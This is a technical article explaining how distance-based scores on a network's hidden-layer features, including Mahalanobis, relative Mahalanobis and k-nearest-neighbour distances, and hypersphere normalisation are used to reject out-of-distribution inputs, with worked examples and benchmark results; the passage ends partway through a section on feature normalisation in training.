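# Clustered features and novelty detection: how normalisation and clustering losses shape a network's hidden layer so that unfamiliar inputs can be rejected by distance

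## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's hidden layer

In machine learning, novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a model's training data. Ordinary classifiers assign every input to one of those classes, so a network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a picture of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog". They rely on the closed-world assumption that every future input comes from the same source, and the same classes, as the training examples. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives two cases where this assumption fails. Users of a food classifier upload selfies, and a self-driving car encounters an object that was not in its training data, in which case it should hand control back to a person. Ideally, a model would answer "I don't know" in such cases, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) puts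 it in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

One family of methods uses a hidden layer of the network to detect unfamiliar inputs. Inputs of the same class tend to cluster in that layer, and the detector rejects any input that lies far from all the clusters. Some methods measure distances in an existing network. Others change the training to make the clusters tighter and further apart, often on the surface of a sphere.

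### Encoder, features and linear classifier

Most of a classification network is its encoder f, a stack of layers that turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector z = f(x), often several hundred numbers long. This vector, called the input's feature or embedding, consists of the activations of the penultimate layer (the last hidden layer). Since z is a point in space, we can measure its distance from the features of other inputs.

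The other part is a linear classifier. It holds a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each known class k, and it computes one score per class, the logit:

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The network's answer is the class with the largest p_k, and that largest probability is its confidence.

A linear classifier can divide the feature space only along flat boundaries, so training adjusts the encoder until it places cats on one side of a boundary and dogs on the other. Some clustering therefore appears even when the network isn't designed to produce it.

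### Why softmax cannot abstain

The probabilities p_k always add up to one over the known classes, with no share for "none of these". Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, therefore call softmax confidence a relative score, one that ranks the known classes against each other but doesn't show whether any of them fits.

A threshold on confidence often fails to catch unfamiliar inputs, because the network often doesn't give them low, evenly spread probabilities. A two-class example shows why. Suppose that in a two-dimensional feature space, cats cluster around (2, 0) and dogs around (−2, 0). Let the logits be z₁ for cat and −z₁ for dog, where z₁ is the first coordinate. The probability of "cat" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2z₁)).

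| Feature | Distance to the nearer cluster centre | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0), a typical cat | 0 | 98.2% |
| (0, 0), halfway between the clusters | 2 | 50% |
| (10, 0), far out on the cat side | 8 | over 99.9999% |
| (2, 50), far off to the side | 50 | 98.2% |

Confidence here depends only on a point's distance from the line z₁ = 0, the boundary between cats and dogs. The point halfway between the clusters gets low confidence. The network labels the point fifty units from any cat as a cat, with about the same confidence as for an ordinary cat, and it labels the point at (10, 0) as a cat with higher confidence than it gives the real cats.

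The same is true with more classes. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, likens the softmax regions for three classes to the Mercedes-Benz logo, with three sectors radiating from one point. Each sector extends to infinity, even if the training data occupy only a small part of it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in the input space of ReLU networks, a very common kind in which each hidden unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input x scaled up to αx eventually enters one region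 and stays there as α grows. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the probability of its class tends to 1. This holds for almost every x, on the mild condition that no two logits have identical weights within a region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way of softening softmax, does not change this limit.

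The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95% on test images from those ten classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 76% on CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred other classes. They also scaled up images of random noise, typically by a factor of about 8, until the confidence reached 99.9%, and then forced the results back into the valid range of pixel values. The confidence was still above 95% for nearly all of these images.

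In the same paper, Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. They proved that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probability when an input is far from every training point, because its logits depend on distance to the data, unlike those of a linear classifier. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) contains a proof that adding a suitable output class also prevents arbitrarily high confidence on such inputs.

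Softmax confidence can still rank inputs fairly well even when its absolute value means little. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a probability. But when they compared pairs of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher confidence in about 90% of them.

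The ranking is weakest when the unfamiliar input closely resembles a known class, and a better encoder does not reliably fix this. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 aircraft variants and tested it on 50 others. Among unseen aircraft that received a confidence of at least 0.9, a standard confidence threshold accepted 48% with an older encoder, ResNet50, and 87% with the much stronger DINOv2. The share of known aircraft that the system both accepted and named correctly also rose, from 10% to 50%. The thresholds did not reject the same share of known aircraft with both encoders, so the rise from 48% to 87% may overstate the encoder's effect.

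### Related tasks and kinds of shift

Several research communities study unfamiliar inputs under different names. Yang and colleagues sort the tasks by what the detector learns from and what it must output. Handwritten digits illustrate the differences.

In one-class anomaly detection, all the training data count as a single "normal" class. For example, a detector might train only on images of the digit 3 and then have to flag the other nine digits. In novelty detection, the training data can include many known classes. A detector might train on six digits and treat the other four as novel, but it outputs only "known" or "novel". Open-set recognition uses the same split, but the system must also name the digit whenever it accepts an input.

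Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a term that dates from 2017, is mostly open-set recognition with different conventions. Its benchmarks treat one whole dataset as known, or in-distribution (ID), and draw the novel inputs from other datasets. OOD methods may also use extra training data, which open-set researchers discourage. A detector that gives each input a single familiarity score can be applied to any of these tasks, and researchers often use the names interchangeably.

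A more important distinction is between semantic shift, where inputs come from new classes (a truck shown to an animal classifier), and covariate shift, where inputs from known classes look different (a blurred dog or a cartoon of one). For most purposes, a classifier should reject the truck and still call the blurred dog a dog. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want to reject any input that differs from the training images in any way. In what follows, "novel inputs" mostly means inputs from classes absent from training.

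Researchers also grade novel inputs by difficulty, calling them near-OOD if they resemble the known classes and far-OOD if they differ greatly from them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, includes tests with CIFAR-10 as the known set, whose classes are aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. It treats CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD because both consist of pictures of particular objects, such as apples and bottles. Its far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed about 2,500 images from the novel sets because they overlapped with the known classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this split.

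*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, states that far-OOD images differ from the known ones in style as well as class. A detector can therefore do well on them by picking up odd colours or textures, even if it is insensitive to new classes. The "near" label is also relative. CIFAR-100 counts as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, although an apple is not very like a truck. An unseen aircraft variant is much closer to known aircraft than most CIFAR-100 classes are to CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues stopped defining nearness by meaning and instead grouped the novel datasets by how badly detectors did on them.

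### The threshold rule, FPR95 and AUROC

Nearly every detector in this literature comes down to one number per input, S(x), with higher values for more familiar inputs. The rule is:

accept x as known if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise reject it

S(x) may be the softmax confidence or a measure of how close the feature z lies to the nearest cluster. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to choose λ, which is to set it so that a high fraction of known inputs, typically 95%, passes. This is convenient because it requires no examples of novel inputs, and in practice nobody has a representative set of them.

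FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when λ is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower values are better. Suppose a test has 100 known and 100 novel inputs, and λ is set so that only the 5 lowest-scoring known inputs fall below it. If 47 of the novel inputs score at or above λ, FPR95 is 47%.

The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. For example, known scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and novel scores of 0.7 and 0.3 form six pairs. The known score is higher in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

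Neither measure reflects how rare novel inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, the detector from the FPR95 example rejects 53 of the novel inputs and 495 of the 9,900 known ones, so about nine in ten of its rejections are false alarms.

Papers are also inconsistent about which group counts as "positive". The definition above treats known inputs as positive, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Zhang and colleagues do the reverse and give high scores to novel inputs. The choice changes FPR95 but not AUROC. Under the reverse convention, FPR95 is the share of known inputs rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel inputs. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without comment, so FPR95 figures from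 different papers may not be comparable.

### The central argument

The idea of rejecting by distance in a late layer goes back at least to Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. They started from "open space risk", the risk of giving a known label to something far from all known training data, and argued that one should measure "far" in a network's feature space and not in pixels. Their method, OpenMax, represents each class by the average of its training vectors and uses the distance to that average to estimate the probability that an input is unknown. (The vectors were the logits. Bendale and Boult call that layer "penultimate", one step later than the usage here.)

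Later work moved back a layer, to the features z, and began to shape the clusters during training. Ming and colleagues, for example, train with one loss term that draws each input towards the prototype of its class, a vector that stands for the class as a whole, and another that spreads the prototypes apart. The reasoning behind such methods has three premises:

1. Training can make the features of each known class tight and keep the classes well separated.
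2. Novel inputs then land outside the clusters.
3. A distance score reveals when a feature lies outside every cluster.

If all three hold, a threshold on the distance score rejects novel inputs.

Anyone with the training data and some held-out examples of the known classes can check premise 1. Premise 3 depends largely on choosing a suitable distance. Premise 2 is the disputed one, because it concerns inputs that play no part in training. Ming and colleagues present it as the assumption behind distance-based methods. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on the known classes gives no good reason to expect it to hold.

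## Measuring how far an input lies from the known classes

Distance scores differ mainly in how they summarise the training features. Some use one point per class, some also use the shape of the clusters, and some use the features of every training example. None of them changes the network. After training, one pass over the training data collects the features, and the detector compares each new input's features with them.

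### Distance to the nearest prototype

The simplest prototype for class c is the mean of its N_c training features:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ z_i, summed over the training inputs i of class c

The Euclidean score is the straight-line distance to the nearest prototype, with a minus sign so that familiar inputs score high:

S(x) = −min_c ‖z − μ_c‖

A single threshold on this score puts a ball of the same radius around every prototype, so it suits classes that form round clusters of similar width.

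The cosine score compares directions only:

S(x) = max_c (z · μ_c) / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖)

Using cosine similarity assumes that the length of a feature vector carries no information about familiarity. In the earlier example, with cats around (2, 0) and dogs around (−2, 0), the point (2, 50) is far from the cats by both measures, with a distance of 50 and a cosine of 0.04. The measures disagree sharply about the point (10, 0). It lies 8 units from the cat prototype, but its cosine is 1, the highest possible value, so a cosine detector accepts it at any threshold.

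### Mahalanobis distance

Real clusters are rarely round. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed measuring each deviation relative to how much the known inputs vary in that direction. Their score needs the class means and one covariance matrix, which pools the deviations of all N training features from their own class means:

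Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in class c} (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, and the score, are

MD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

S(x) = −min_c MD_c(z)

If the axes line up with the directions of variation, this is a sum of squared deviations, each divided by the variance along its axis. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and variances of 9 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second.

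| Test point | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = (4, 0) | 4 | 16 / 9 = 1.8 |
| B = (0, 2) | 2 | 4 / 0.25 = 16 |

Euclidean distance ranks A as more unfamiliar than B. But known inputs often vary by 3 units along the first axis, so A is only 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, while B is 4 standard deviations away. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this spread, so it ranks B as more unfamiliar.

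The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues motivated this by a link to softmax. Under these assumptions, the log-density of class c is −½ MD_c(z) plus a constant, and multiplying it out gives

−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in z, the same form as an ordinary classifier's logits. The cancelled term is the one that grows as z moves away from all the data, so softmax confidence loses information that a distance score keeps.

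Gaussian clusters lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on features that aren't Gaussian. Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of softmax. This result supports the class means, but it is weaker evidence about the edges of the clusters, where a detector's threshold lies.

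With CIFAR-10 as the known set and house numbers as the novel one, the score reached an AUROC of 93.92%, compared with 89.88% for softmax confidence. Lee and colleagues raised this to 99.14% by also perturbing the input slightly and combining scores from many layers. The multi-layer version did poorly when Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, with a near-OOD AUROC of 60.43%, against 84.20% for the penultimate layer alone. Zhang and colleagues also object that Lee and colleagues used test samples to help choose settings.

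### When the covariance is nearly singular

Dividing by the variance causes trouble when the variance is close to zero. Suppose the second coordinate in the example above has a variance of only 0.0001 in the training data. An ordinary input whose second coordinate is off by 0.05 then gets 0.0025 / 0.0001 = 25 from that coordinate alone. An input at (12, 0), four standard deviations out along the first axis, gets only 144 / 9 = 16, so the detector would reject the ordinary input first.

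Directions with little or no sample variance are common in practice, because a covariance matrix estimated from n points in d dimensions has rank at most n − 1. With fewer points than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse. Software then usually uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions with no variance but still gives huge weight to those with almost none.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated this effect. They trained a language model to classify chatbot requests from five examples per class, then varied only the number of points used to estimate the covariance Σ of its 768-dimensional features. AUROC was 84.98% with 60 points and 98.92% with about 30,000. The features therefore already separated known from novel requests, and the lower score came mostly from a poor estimate of Σ.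 Most of the improvement came within the first 400 points, while the matrix was still singular, so a usable estimate doesn't require full rank.

The standard remedy, shrinkage, blends the estimate with a round cloud of the same average variance:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / d) I

Here tr Σ is the sum of the variances and I is the identity matrix. At α = 1, the score ranks inputs as Euclidean distance does. With α = 0.1, the second variance in the example rises from 0.0001 to about 0.45. The ordinary input's deviation then adds less than 0.01 to its score, while the input at (12, 0) still scores about 17. In Talur and colleagues' five-example setting, the same α raised AUROC from 85.13% to 94.39%. On a dataset with 1,500 training features, it barely changed AUROC (96.07% without, 96.05% with). *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) still uses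 shrinkage for high-dimensional features, with α calculated from the data by Ledoit and Wolf's formula.

A few outlying training features can also stretch the covariance towards novel inputs and make them appear closer than they are, as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance can fail badly even with plenty of data. Zhang and colleagues computed it on the features of networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high softmax probability for the correct class. The table gives near-OOD AUROC from OpenOOD v1.5, where ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

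| Known set | Network | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.20% | 89.80% | 88.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 58.69% | 80.15% | 80.27% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 61.93% | 82.57% | 83.34% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 55.44% | 76.99% | 76.02% |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the plain score is not far above chance. The relative version does more than 20 points better, but only matches softmax confidence.

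Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, introduced the relative version and explained the failure. After a suitable rotation of the axes, the distance is a sum over directions:

MD(z) = Σ_j l_j² / λ_j

where l_j is the deviation along direction j and λ_j is the variance there. For a known input, every term averages 1, however small the variance. If the classes differ in only a few directions, the hundreds of others add a large random total that has nothing to do with novelty.

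Ren and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. Two known classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first coordinate, two novel classes have means of −3 and +3, and the other 1,023 coordinates have the same distribution for all four classes. The standard deviation is 0.25 throughout. A novel input is about 8 standard deviations from the nearest known class, so the first coordinate alone separates known from novel inputs cleanly. This gap adds 64 to the novel input's squared distance, measured in standard deviations. But the squared distances of known inputs vary around 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so a random known input and a random novel one typically differ by about 66 through chance alone. These figures imply an AUROC of about 83%, and Ren and colleagues measured 83.13%.

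The repair has four steps:

1. Compute MD_k(z) for every class k, as before.
2. Fit a single Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels. Its mean is μ_0 and its covariance is Σ_0, and the distance to it is MD_0(z) = (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0).
3. Subtract: RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z).
4. Use the smallest difference as the score: S(x) = −min_k RMD_k(z).

The class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical in directions where the classes don't differ, so their terms cancel. The overall Gaussian is much wider in directions where the classes do differ, so MD_0 is small there and subtracting it leaves most of MD_k. In the simulation, the variance of all the training data along the first coordinate is 1.0625. A typical novel input scores 64 − 9/1.0625, or about 55.5, and a known input at the centre of its class scores about −1. The terms for the other 1,023 coordinates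 cancel, and AUROC rises to 100%.

In a network trained on CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images differed from known images in the 120 feature directions with the largest variance but resembled them in the rest. Subtraction raised AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01%. Keeping only the top directions also helped, with AUROC peaking at 79.72% for 76 directions, but this method requires choosing how many to keep.

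Subtraction can also remove useful evidence. If an input lies ten standard deviations out along a direction that all the classes share, this deviation adds 100 to both distances and nothing to their difference. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, plain Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the relative version (94.42% against 93.09%). They conjectured that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions, so subtraction had little left to correct.

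The relative score can be read as a probability in two ways. Ren and colleagues treated it as a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the input is under one class with how likely it is under the training data as a whole. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, related it to a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that always reserves some probability for a cluster not yet seen. They proved that the relative score closely tracks the log-odds that an input belongs to an existing cluster, provided each class has many examples and the class means are spread widely relative to the examples within each class. In their tests, the two scores gave the same near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to two decimal places. The mixture model assumes that a new class has its own centre, drawn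 from the same broad distribution as the known ones. This assumption is a precise version of premise 2, and the proof is not evidence that a trained encoder satisfies it.

Linderman and colleagues also tested the shared covariance and found that, on the features of a vision transformer, the covariances of ImageNet classes differed by more than sampling error can explain. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 classes, giving each class its own matrix raises the number of distinct entries from 295,000 to about 295 million. Even with a prior that pulled the class matrices towards their average, this model improved near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 89.83% to 90.63%, and on ImageNet it scored 70.66%, against 80.03% for the relative score. A much simpler model, with one variance per direction and one overall scale per class, reached 80.98% on ImageNet, slightly above the relative score.

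### Distance to the k-th nearest training feature

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption about cluster shape altogether. Their detector stores every training feature, divided by its length. For a new input it does the same division, sorts the stored features by Euclidean distance, and uses the distance to the k-th closest:

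S(x) = −r_k(z) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

The distance r_k from an input's feature vector z to the k-th nearest of the n stored training features gives an estimate of how dense those features are around z. The density is roughly k / (n · c · r_k^(m−1)), where m is the number of dimensions and c is a constant, so a larger r_k means a lower density. The exponent is m − 1 because features of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere.

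If k is small, a few odd training examples can make an empty region look populated. If k is very large, the nearest neighbours include points from other clusters. Sun and colleagues used validation to choose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The method still applies one distance threshold to every class, so it will tend to reject known inputs from sparse classes. Sun and colleagues also proved that if novel inputs are spread evenly over the regions where known features are rare, thresholding r_k matches the best possible decision rule, with estimated densities in place of true ones. This proof also assumes premise 2.

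To support their approach, they reported that the features of each class failed a standard normality test. With thousands of examples per class, such a test detects even slight departures, so failing it doesn't alone show that the Gaussian assumption does much harm. The detection results are more informative. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 29.15% for nearest neighbours and 37.94% for plain Mahalanobis distance, although Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five novel sets and far worse on the other two. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the figures were 54.68% and 87.43%.

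### The same scores on different networks

Most of these comparisons use a handful of networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five novel datasets. The table shows FPR95, where lower is better, for a few of these classifiers. Both Mahalanobis scores in these columns use the features without first dividing them by their length.

| Network | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
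| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA02-L | 19.7% | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 30.8% | 54.3% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.6% | 36.9% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 62.5% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive loss | 95.5% | 90.2% | 47.0% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 41.8% | 48.9% |

The large advantage of the relative score in OpenOOD v1.5 almost disappears here. It beats the plain score on 29 of the 44 networks, but by less than a point on average. Nearest neighbours, which beat plain Mahalanobis distance in Sun and colleagues' tests, come last. The relative score was far better than the plain one on Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50, which was trained with cross-entropy and has 76% accuracy, but it is 13 points worse on Müller and Hein's, which was also trained with cross-entropy and has 81% accuracy. The two networks share an architecture and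 known classes, so the difference must come largely from how they were trained.

Müller and Hein traced the failures of the plain score to its two assumptions, that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes share the same variances. If the features of a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their lengths would be nearly constant. In the SwinV2-B network, the lengths vary far more than that, both within and between classes, and the variances of individual classes differ strongly from the shared estimate. Short feature vectors get small distances whether or not the input is known. Nearly blank images tend to produce such vectors, so a detector can accept a plain black square as familiar. Both assumptions roughly hold in the "augreg" transformer. On NINCO, a near-OOD set, the plain score accepts 31.3% of novel images with augreg and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B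 is the more accurate classifier.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, reached a similar conclusion with a range of pretrained vision models. The relative score helped in most cases, and most of all on models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which fits Ren and colleagues' conjecture. But the earlier explanation does not fit every model. When Janiak and colleagues recomputed the distance from only some of the directions, one pretrained transformer did best mainly with the low-variance ones, the kind that had only added noise in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, so no fixed rule about which directions to use will suit every network. Newer variants include *MahaVar* (2026), which adds the variance of an input's distances across classes.

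### Storage and computation

The table below shows the storage needed for C classes, d feature dimensions and n training inputs. The last column is for ImageNet with a ResNet-50, where C = 1,000, d = 2,048 and n is about 1.2 million.

| Score | Numbers to store | ImageNet example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest prototype | C·d | 2 million |
| Mahalanobis | C·d + d² | 6 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | about C·d + 2d² | 10 million |
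| k-th nearest feature | n·d | 2.5 billion |

At four bytes per number, Mahalanobis distance needs about 25 megabytes of storage and nearest neighbours needs 10 gigabytes. The computation per input scales in the same way if the Mahalanobis detector applies the inverse covariance once, as a change of coordinates, and then measures ordinary distances to the class means. *ReMaD* (2026) rules out nearest neighbours because the method takes too many resources on large datasets.

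Search time was less of a problem in Sun and colleagues' tests. Processing one ImageNet picture, including running the network itself, took 7.04 milliseconds with softmax confidence, 10.31 with nearest neighbours and an optimised search library, and 35.83 with Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis figure probably reflects their implementation, since that distance requires far fewer operations than a search through 1.2 million features. When they kept a random 1% of the training features and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 was 54.32% instead of 54.68%, storage fell to about 100 megabytes, and the extra time was too small to measure.

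## Putting features on a unit sphere

Müller and Hein traced many failures of Mahalanobis distance to variation in the lengths of feature vectors. Hypersphere normalisation removes this variation by dividing each feature vector by its own length:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖, where ‖z‖ = √(z₁² + … + z_d²)

For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). All normalised features have length 1, so they lie on a unit sphere and differ only in direction. Normalisation discards the original length ‖z‖, known as the feature norm.

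On this surface, distance and angle carry the same information. If two vectors u and v of length 1 meet at an angle θ, then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so sorting by Euclidean distance gives the same order as sorting by cosine similarity.

The word "normalisation" covers three practices in this literature, and a result about one need not hold for the others:

- With feature normalisation in training, the network passes ẑ instead of z to its linear classifier, so the loss depends only on directions.
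- With logit normalisation in training, known as LogitNorm, the loss divides the vector of logits by its length. The features themselves keep their lengths.
- With test-time normalisation, the network trains as usual and only the detector divides by the feature norm. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector works this way.

### Why cross-entropy makes features longer

For an input of class y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. In terms of the logits, this equals

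log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s_j − s_y))

Suppose the network classifies an input correctly, so that s_y is the largest logit. If we ignore the offsets b_k, doubling the length of the feature z doubles the gap between s_y and every other logit. This lowers the loss without changing the feature's direction. With two classes and logits of 1 and −1, the probability of the correct class is 88.1% and the loss is 0.127. Doubling the feature's length raises the probability to 98.2% and cuts the loss to 0.018.

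The loss never reaches zero, so lengthening the vector always reduces it a little further. In practice, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the growth. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also describes this pressure to lengthen the vector from which the network computes its logits.

Feature normalisation in training removes the pressure. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the original feature is

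∂L/∂z = (1/‖z‖) (I − ẑẑᵀ) ∂L/∂ẑ

The matrix I − ẑẑᵀ removes the gradient's component along z. The remaining gradient is perpendicular to z, so training can reduce the loss only by turning the feature towards the right class.

### Why a normalised softmax needs a scale

If the class weight vectors also have length 1, each logit is the cosine of the angle θ_k between the feature and the weight vector of class k. Cosines only range from −1 to 1, which is too narrow for softmax to produce confident probabilities. The usual solution is to multiply them by a scale s (without a subscript, to distinguish it from the logits s_k):

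p_k = exp(s cos θ_k) / Σ_j exp(s cos θ_j)

Many papers write 1/τ instead of s and call τ the temperature.

The weight vectors now act as prototypes. With C classes spread as evenly as possible, any two prototypes have a cosine of −1/(C − 1). The best position for a feature is exactly on its own prototype, where its cosine is 1. The probability there is

p_max = 1 / (1 + (C − 1) exp(−s C/(C − 1)))

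For ten classes and s = 1, the exponential is exp(−10/9) ≈ 0.329, so p_max = 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.329) ≈ 0.25.

| Scale s | Best probability, 10 classes | Best probability, 1,000 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.2% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 95.7% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At s = 1, a perfectly placed feature and a badly placed one both get low probabilities for the correct class, so their losses are similar. When s is very large, the loss can be tiny even for a feature that is still far from its prototype. With ten classes and s = 100, a feature whose cosine to its own prototype is just 0.1 higher than its cosine to each of the other nine already has a loss of about 0.0004. Training then barely pulls it any closer, and the cluster can stay loose. The scale therefore affects how tight the clusters become, as well as how confident the classifier looks.

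### Random directions and trained features

Distance-based rejection looks easy in high dimensions if we suppose that the feature ẑ of a novel input points in a random direction, because it would then usually be nearly perpendicular to any given prototype. If we rotate the axes so that the prototype lies along the first one, the cosine of the angle between the feature and the prototype is the first coordinate of ẑ. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

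In 128 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.088, so the angle between them is usually within about 5° of 90°. The chance that a random direction falls within 60° of a given prototype is less than one in a billion. If novel inputs had features pointing in random directions, almost any cosine threshold would reject them.

But a trained encoder doesn't produce random directions. It applies the same filters to every input, and a fox will activate many of the filters that training developed for dogs. The architecture also limits the angles between features. In a ResNet, the penultimate activations are averages of ReLU outputs, so none of them is negative and no two features can be more than 90° apart. If we take random Gaussian vectors and drop the minus signs, the typical angle between them is about 50°.

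Training also reduces the number of dimensions the features really use, as *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes for supervised networks. Ten evenly spread prototypes span only nine dimensions. A random direction within those nine has about a 7% chance of landing within 60° of a given prototype.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that novel inputs tend to concentrate in one region of a trained network's feature space. They used the distance from the centre of that region as a detection score. Such a region may well lie outside the known clusters. *NECO*, a detector from 2024, relies on the observation that known and novel features become closer to perpendicular as training proceeds. These findings come from particular networks and datasets, and the geometry of the sphere doesn't guarantee them. The sphere has plenty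 of room outside the clusters, but whether a novel input lands there depends on the encoder.

### Normalising features during training

Aytekin, Ni and colleagues (2018) ran an early experiment with autoencoders, networks that learn without class labels to compress an input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it. In *Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with l2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations*, they forced each code to have length 1 during training, then grouped the codes with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters and represents each cluster by its centre.

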